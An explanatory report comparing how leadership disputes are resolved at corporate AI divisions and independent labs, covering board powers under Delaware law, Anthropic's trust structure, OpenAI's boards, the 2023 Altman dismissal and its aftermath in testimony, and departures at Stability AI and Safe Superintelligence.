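# How leadership conflicts at AI companies end: divisions of large corporations compared with independent labs

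## Who has the power to remove the head of an AI lab?

Some of the organizations that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence models are divisions of large corporations, and others are independent companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, the company that owns Google, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple also have in-house AI groups. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent. Leaders at these organizations disagree about budgets and strategy, and also about how much risk to take with a technology that some of them have called a danger to humanity. Some of these disagreements have ended with a senior person losing their job or their team, or reporting to a new boss.

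How a leadership conflict at an AI lab ends depends a good deal on who owns the lab. An AI division is a lab that a large company, its corporate parent, owns or runs as a unit. The head of the division is a senior manager with a boss. An independent lab has no parent, though it may rely heavily on an outside investor for money or computing power. Its chief executive answers to the lab's own board of directors.

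Company law explains much of the difference, and Delaware's matters most here because OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 142* reproduces the section that lets either the bylaws (a company's internal rules) or the board decide how officers such as the chief executive are chosen and how long they serve. Shareholders elect the directors. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California, but those states divide these powers in much the same way.

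### Inside a corporate parent

At a large technology company, the chief executive decides whether to remove the head of the AI division, unless the division head reports to another executive, who then makes the decision. The board directs the company but leaves the chief executive to run it and appoint the managers below. The chief executive can also reduce the division head's power without dismissing them, by appointing somebody above them or by moving half the researchers to another group while leaving their title unchanged. These are reorganizations, in which management changes teams, titles and reporting lines without a board vote on the person who loses power.

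Delaware's statute does not require the parent's board to vote on removing a division head, though the board may well hear of the plan beforehand, especially if the person is famous. A parent's bylaws could require a vote for its most senior officers, and whether an AI chief is one of them varies by company.

The division head has no vote on the decision, and even a seat on the parent's board would bring only one vote among many. They can still try persuasion, appeal to directors or large shareholders, rely on whatever their employment contract promises, or resign. The removal can happen quickly because it requires no meeting or vote, and staff may learn of it from the same memo that puts it into effect.

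### At an independent lab

At an independent lab, a majority of the directors at a properly called meeting can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive, unless the charter or bylaws set a higher bar. Under the default rule in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 142. Officers*, the board then names a successor unless the bylaws give that job to someone else. The chief executive usually sits on the board too, so the outcome depends on who the other directors are, who chose them and how many of them must vote for dismissal.

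Shareholders generally cannot remove a company's head themselves. In 2015 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* explains that the court thought such a bylaw would keep directors from one of their most important functions, although a company may still write the power into its charter. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) summarizes a later case in which stockholders tried to remove a chief executive by written consent, and the court held that hiring and firing officers was the board's responsibility.

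Only shareholders, not fellow directors, can remove a director, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A chief executive who loses a board vote by four to three therefore cannot remove the four directors in the majority. A shareholder who wants the chief executive gone has to change the board first, so that the new directors can remove the chief executive.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer shares to the public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, puts the trust's share at four seats, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trustees choose new trustees, but the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin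 Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

The votes of four of Anthropic's seven directors are enough to remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI巨头CEO自曝：公司治理机构可随时解雇我* (2026), a Chinese report by IT之家, says Amodei told Bloomberg in a June 2026 interview that the company's governance body can dismiss him at any time. If he meant the Long-Term Benefit Trust, he left out a step, because the trust picks directors and the directors dismiss the chief executive.

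The trust's side also lacked a majority in October 2026, because one of its four board seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed three directors from the trust's side: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If those six had split evenly, a motion to dismiss the chief executive would have failed for lack of a majority. He could break ties at the time, except where he had a conflict of interest, but he would not have needed that power to keep his job.

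The trust is also not entirely free to choose all four of its directors. One of them is a "designated" director, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch article. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. If the founders' three directors supported the chief executive and the trust's other three wanted him out, the designated director would have the deciding vote, and employees could end up choosing that director.

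OpenAI has two boards, one for its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the company, OpenAI Group. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Delaware's attorney general made that control a condition of not opposing the company's October 2025 restructuring (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) preserves it for as long as the foundation holds a special class of stock. The foundation could legally remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, by replacing the company's directors with others who would dismiss him.

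In practice, the two boards have mostly the same members, including Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that within a year the nonprofit would need at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Two such directors are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez of the bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. Having a second board adds a check mainly to the extent that shared members would vote differently in each role. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in the Inquirer's report, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a little unfair, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November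 2023, although he returned within days.

### Shareholders who can choose the board

A controlling shareholder is a person or company with enough votes to choose the board, even if it doesn't own most of the company. Dual-class stock lets founders sell shares to the public while keeping most of the votes. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

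Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. An AI chief who loses an argument with him has no one to appeal to, because his votes decide who sits on the board. At Alphabet, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shares that carry extra votes, so the head of its AI division could in principle appeal to them against a hired chief executive. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have no controlling shareholder. Their boards are freer to dismiss a chief executive, but it is hard to imagine one doing so to keep a division head.

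When a founder controls an independent lab, the board's vote is close to a formality, because the founder can replace directors who vote the other way and soon have the decision reversed.

Anthropic divides this kind of control between two holders. The trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the directors. The company's seven founders jointly hold another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing. But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A falling-out among the founders could therefore let public shareholders choose three directors.

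The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left, for 90 days, in the company that holds it. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Shareholders can usually remove a director without cause, but staggered boards are among the exceptions.

### Investors who hold no votes, or few

An AI lab's board can be formally independent even though the lab relies on another company's computers. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, slightly more than the foundation's 26%, but it appoints none of the directors. Its influence comes through contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 deal, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI verifiably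 reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks), whichever comes first.

Directors who dismiss a chief executive still need computing power and the next round of funding for the lab. A large investor can put either in doubt without casting a vote, and if it has its own AI division, it can offer jobs to everyone who wants to leave with the ousted leader. The dismissal remains valid, but this pressure can make it too difficult to sustain.

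Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. In a May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's processors. Having several suppliers makes Anthropic less vulnerable to a threat from any one of them. A threat from Amazon would still be serious, because Anthropic describes Amazon's cloud business as its primary provider and training partner.

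### Companies that fit neither type neatly

A subsidiary may have its own board, but the parent owns the shares and can replace the directors, so the board has power in name only unless a contract protects it. When a larger company absorbs a lab, as SpaceX did with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the lab becomes an AI division and its head becomes a manager whom the new parent can move. A lab that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, keeps its own board but takes on outside shareholders and new disclosure duties. OpenAI may do the same. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a share sale without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

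| Type of company | Who decides | Who must agree | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI division, no controlling shareholder (Microsoft, Amazon, Apple) | Parent's chief executive | Usually nobody | Appeal to the parent's directors; resign |
| AI division, founders hold the votes (Alphabet) | Parent's chief executive | Usually nobody, but the founders could step in | Appeal to the founders; resign |
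| AI division, chief executive holds the votes (Meta) | Chief executive | Nobody | Bargain; resign |
| Independent lab whose directors a foundation or trust appoints (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Majority of the board | Nobody in law; staff and big investors in practice | Rally staff and investors; press for new directors |
| Independent lab with a controlling founder | The founder, through the board | Directors the founder can replace | Resign; sue |
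| Subsidiary with a nominal board | Parent | The subsidiary's directors, as a formality | Invoke any contract with the parent; resign |
| Lab that a larger company has absorbed | New parent's chief executive | Usually nobody | Same as in an AI division |
| Lab with publicly traded shares | Majority of the board | Same as before the sale | Same as before, plus an appeal to any shareholders whose votes count |

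### Which cases, and why these

This report compares Google DeepMind and the AI divisions of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and some smaller independent labs. A dispute counts as a leadership conflict if it concerns who runs a lab or the lab's direction, and ends with a senior person leaving or losing a post, responsibilities or a reporting line.

The cases compared here are limited to those that journalists, courts or the participants have documented. This makes it hard to tell whether corporate labs settle their conflicts more quietly. If a parent company once moved an AI chief aside so discreetly that no outsider noticed, that case is missing, though it would have been the best evidence that they do. The known cases are also few, and the companies differ in much besides ownership, including their age and how much of their business depends on AI. The cases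 can show how each way of removing a leader works in practice, but a count of them would be weak evidence of how often either kind of company has such a fight.

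## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had voted against him then left the board. Few corporate fights are so well documented, partly because it happened in public and most of the participants later had to testify about it in a lawsuit.

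### Four votes out of six

At the time, one board governed OpenAI's nonprofit and, through it, the commercial company that sold ChatGPT. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI and had helped found it: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed him and Brockman from the board.

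OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. The rule that only shareholders can remove a director did not protect Altman and Brockman, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. The four directors who voted to remove Altman were the smallest possible majority on a board of six, so he would have stayed if any one of them had refused.

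In sworn testimony from October 2025, part of which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited because it didn't seem feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam." The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had all left the board in 2023.

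Sutskever took his complaints to the three outside directors, and one or all of them (he thought probably D'Angelo) asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the directors a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process," that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which hindered its work. The directors gave no other reason and no examples.

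### Friday to Tuesday

Altman learned of the decision on a video call minutes before it took effect. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning, though his company had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI. By Monday he was saying that "surprises are bad" and promising changes in how OpenAI was governed, according to *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023).

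OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that it would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the director who liked it most. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

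On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati and two other executives were pressing for a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team, according to Fortune (2023).

More than 710 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter, issued on Monday, threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One later count reached 745 signatures. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

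The deal came late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Shear, whom the old board had hired two days earlier, wrote that he was "deeply pleased."

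### Why a board with the law on its side lost

No court or shareholder overruled the directors. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the board's four remaining seats and could have outvoted him to keep Altman out. But they could not make employees stay, and without its researchers the lab would have been worth very little to its mission or to anyone else.

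A threat of mass resignation is normally hard to believe, since each person who quits gives up a salary and can't be sure that the others will follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. In a message to staff a week later, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to take everyone in if he failed to get his company back (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

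Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He could achieve that with Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. He had most reason to fear the outcome the directors were offering, which left Altman free to go elsewhere.

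OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power, as well as the funding to pay for it. Sutskever told the jury that with no funding "there is no big computer." Nadella said Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed: "It all just doesn't disappear." The directors had no comparable fallback, so Microsoft could influence them without threatening to cut them off.

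Many employees had money at stake as well. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares, including employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned. We don't know how many employees signed the letter because of the money. Some were loyal to Altman, some probably disliked the way the directors had acted, and Toner later said that many had feared retaliation if they didn't back him.

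The directors made all this worse by refusing to explain their decision. Nadella testified that he could not get them to explain clearly what Altman had done, and he suspected "jealousies." Employees faced the possible collapse of their company, and the only explanation they had was a vague phrase about candor. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning staff to tell them there had been an "evil coup."

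The board may have stayed silent partly because of where its evidence came from. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. By Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back, so publishing the memo would have exposed the interim chief executive as the main source of the case against him. With its best witness now on Altman's side, the board could safely say little, though the directors may also have had legal reasons to keep quiet.

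The board had prepared badly for this kind of conflict. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Although he worked with OpenAI's employees, he misjudged their reaction, saying he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way."

Toner's remark about the mission sounded callous to the executives, but it pointed to the only leverage the directors had left. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, so in principle they could have let the company fall apart. If the staff and Microsoft had believed the directors would do this, the bargaining might have gone differently. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No.'"

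### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. It found that the cause was a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company.

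WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." This vindicates Altman less than it seems to, because boards may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust and seldom have to show that his conduct left them no choice. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

OpenAI did not publish the investigation report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary contains no example of a statement the directors thought misleading and no finding on whether Altman had misled them. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman remembered the new directors being briefed orally on the details, and that another person involved disputed this.

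Taylor and Summers, the two directors in charge of the review, had also joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. At the 2026 trial, jurors saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates for the new board. That doesn't show that the review was biased, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either director's independence. But the report is unpublished, so outsiders can't check the committee's account of it.

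### What the witnesses said under oath

Much more about the dismissal became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission. Altman's dismissal was a side issue in the case, but it was relevant to whether jurors should believe Altman. Sutskever gave his deposition on October 1, 2025, during discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

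On the first page of his memo, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He had also sent the board a memo criticizing Brockman, which his lawyers had not handed over to Musk's side.

The memo looked less reliable when OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through it. Sutskever had written that the startup accelerator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He had also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, without thinking to ask Brockman about it.

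Sutskever's evidence on safety was equally thin. His memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever, who had never spoken to Kwon, conceded under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

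Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. His memo had suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they did. But he had learned nothing that changed his view of the safety-board episode, and some of his complaints came from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

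At the trial in spring 2026, the jury heard recorded testimony from Murati. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said that he had at times deceived her. Her testimony restored some of the memo's credibility, since the person behind most of its secondhand claims had now testified about her own experience. It did not support the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe, which were not her own.

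Fortune (2026) reported that Toner said there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a longer answer from Business Insider, in which she also cited complaints from two of his own managers and "his manipulation of board processes." Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release only because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

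McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit controlling a business, but the design worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also said the directors were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty.

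Altman rejected all of this. Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them, and asked him whether he agreed. He said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. They were also not asked to decide whether Altman had deceived his directors in 2023. Musk had also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg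 Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and that request failed along with his other claims.

### Safety, honesty or power?

The sworn evidence only partly supports the view, common in November 2023, that the dismissal was a fight about safety. OpenAI's staff had long disagreed about how fast to turn research into products, and news reports in the week of the dismissal linked it to a secret research project called Q*. McCauley did worry that the nonprofit was losing control of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were rising. The complaints also covered ChatGPT's release and GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, but in each case the objection was that Altman had withheld information from people or told them something untrue. The directors did not testify that they had dismissed him to stop or delay a particular model, and WilmerHale ruled out safety as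 the cause.

The view that this was a struggle for power is more plausible, at least in Sutskever's case. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and one of the memo's complaints was that Altman had set Pachocki against him. Sutskever waited to act until the board was favorable. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time." Toner's position was also under threat. That October she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman and Sutskever had discussed whether she should leave the board.

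That last detail also makes a conspiracy harder to believe. Sutskever thought Toner's article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her, which would be odd if she were an ally whose vote he needed. He rarely dealt with her or McCauley in 2023. The three outside directors owned no OpenAI shares, and none of them took Altman's job. The merger talks with Anthropic look more suspicious, and OpenAI's lawyer emphasized them, but they took place after the vote and Sutskever opposed them.

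The sworn evidence best supports the explanation that the dispute was over honesty. Four people who had worked with Altman in different roles described much the same behavior, and their accounts match the reason the board gave on the first day. They are not neutral, since all four had fallen out with him, and Sutskever and Murati went on to found rival companies. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and believed that it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain financially from damaging its chief executive.

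Their testimony shows that the directors distrusted Altman and had reasons to. It is weaker evidence that he lied on any particular occasion, because nobody investigated the incidents properly before the vote and WilmerHale's detailed findings remain private.

### The board since then

The new directors had more experience running large organizations. In March 2024 OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a board committee on its mission. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal too late to influence it, gained a nonvoting observer on the board when Altman returned.

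Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had told her it was dissolving both her team, which prepared for the risks of highly capable AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such AI under human control.

In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring divided the old board's powers between the foundation's board and the company's. Summers resigned the next month, after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

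In 2023, four directors could dismiss the chief executive and remove him from the board in one step. With the boards as they stood in May 2026, and assuming an ordinary majority was enough, dismissing Altman would have required the votes of four of the company's seven directors. If too few agreed, five of the foundation's eight directors could have voted to replace those who refused.

The company's directors also have different duties, because OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation and they must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit's board had no duty to investors, so Toner could argue in 2023 that letting the company fail might serve the mission. A director of OpenAI Group would find that argument much harder to defend, except perhaps on safety and security matters, where the terms agreed with the state attorneys general put the mission first.

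## How have conflicts at other independent labs ended?

The November 2023 vote on Sam Altman was unusual, even for an independent lab. In 2017, while negotiating with his OpenAI co-founders over control of the organization, Elon Musk told them in an email that there was "basically never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal" (OpenAI, 2024). The vote on Altman later proved him wrong about OpenAI, but his remark fits the other conflicts described here, at OpenAI in its early years and at Stability AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. None of them is known to have been decided by directors voting against one another. Usually somebody left first, or the person in charge did not need a vote.

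### Musk and OpenAI's other founders

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 55 employees, and Musk was its main funder. He gave it $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the billions of dollars that computing power would cost, but not on who would control the company.

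Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half of the shares and appoint four directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each, so Musk's directors would have outnumbered them until new investors joined the board. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or more. He told jurors in 2026 that he had also expected his majority stake to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

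Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms, but on September 20 they wrote to him that the terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence. Musk had argued that their ability to quit was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company about to build such a system would matter more than any individual in it. The staff's threat to resign in 2023 suggests that Musk had a point. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He later proposed folding the lab into Tesla, his car company, and the others refused.

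The other founders could probably have voted Musk out. When he left, the four remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy. If the board had the same members a few months earlier, the three founders held a majority of its five seats. Brockman testified that they considered voting Musk out, according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. But in November 2017 he wrote in his journal that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him," according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. They left Musk on the board, and he resigned in February 2018.

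OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure in the middle of a post welcoming new donors. It said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, so leaving would spare Musk a potential conflict of interest, and that he would keep donating and advising. The Tesla explanation was partly true, since Musk told the staff he would pursue advanced AI there, but OpenAI left out the fight over control.

OpenAI first published emails about that fight in March 2024, the week after Musk sued, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege* (2024). By then Musk had founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI chose which emails to release and blacked out parts of them, so they are one side's evidence, though Musk's own messages clearly show what he demanded. The 2026 verdict did not settle who had wronged whom, and Musk's lawyer has promised an appeal.

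Musk's funding of OpenAI gave him less leverage than he expected. He stopped his regular donations, but the other founders found a richer backer in Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI then came to depend on Microsoft instead, and in 2023 Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff helped defeat the board.

### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela managed engineers and co-led the language project. Both left at the end of 2020. The fullest account of why they left is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that draws on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

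Some of the quarrels were about what to do with the technology. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. Other quarrels were about power and credit. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language project, and Daniela offered to give up leading it rather than let him join. Dario was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman had arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him.

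OpenAI's leaders also argued about promises Altman had made. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman accepted the condition. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Sutskever and Mira Murati later made similar complaints about Altman.

Amodei was not on the board. He was vice president of research and reported to Altman, much like a division head in a large company. His sister Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, was a director. Altman once accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the directors negative feedback about him. They denied it, and the board did not turn against Altman at the time.

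Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Those terms required Altman to give up his authority over the head of research, which few chief executives would do. Amodei left with his sister and nearly a dozen other employees, and they founded Anthropic.

OpenAI (2020) presented Amodei's departure as friendly. It said that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research," and that Altman looked forward to working with them. Amodei had thanked Altman at a staff meeting and told his colleagues that they all shared the same goal, and neither man mentioned a dispute.

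Amodei has since told one interviewer that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, according to The Decoder. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said he left out of distrust, not only because of a disagreement about safety. He knows his own motives best, but he also runs OpenAI's chief rival, which, according to To Vima, sees its brand as the "healthy alternative." The two reasons are also hard to separate, because someone who doubts that the chief executive keeps his word will also doubt his promises to be careful.

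### Stability AI

Emad Mostaque was the founder and chief executive of Stability AI, the British startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reported that his relationship with two large investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, turned bitter within months. He resigned as chief executive and director on March 22, 2024. Bloomberg reported that his resignation followed quarrels with investors and "waves of senior staff departures" (Fortune, 2024).

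Stability AI gave a different reason, announcing that Mostaque was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI." Its chairman praised his leadership, and the board appointed the chief operating officer and the chief technology officer to run the company together until it found a successor. Mostaque wrote that the decision was his own and that nobody was going to beat "centralized AI with more centralized AI." Computing's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque resigns, advocates for decentralised governance in AI* found the precise meaning of his posts unclear. His resignation is consistent with a belief in decentralization, but that belief doesn't explain why he resigned that week.

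It is unclear how the votes were divided or whether the directors would have dismissed Mostaque if he had tried to stay. Even without a majority, unhappy investors could have made his position very difficult, because any new investor would have wanted to know what had gone wrong. The quarrels probably contributed to his resignation, but this is an inference from the fact that they came before it.

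### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, after he left OpenAI. Co-founder Daniel Gross was its chief executive until June 29, 2025. In a short message to staff and investors posted on its website, SSI (2025) said Gross's time there had been "winding down" and thanked him for his early contributions. Sutskever became chief executive, and the third co-founder, Daniel Levy, became president.

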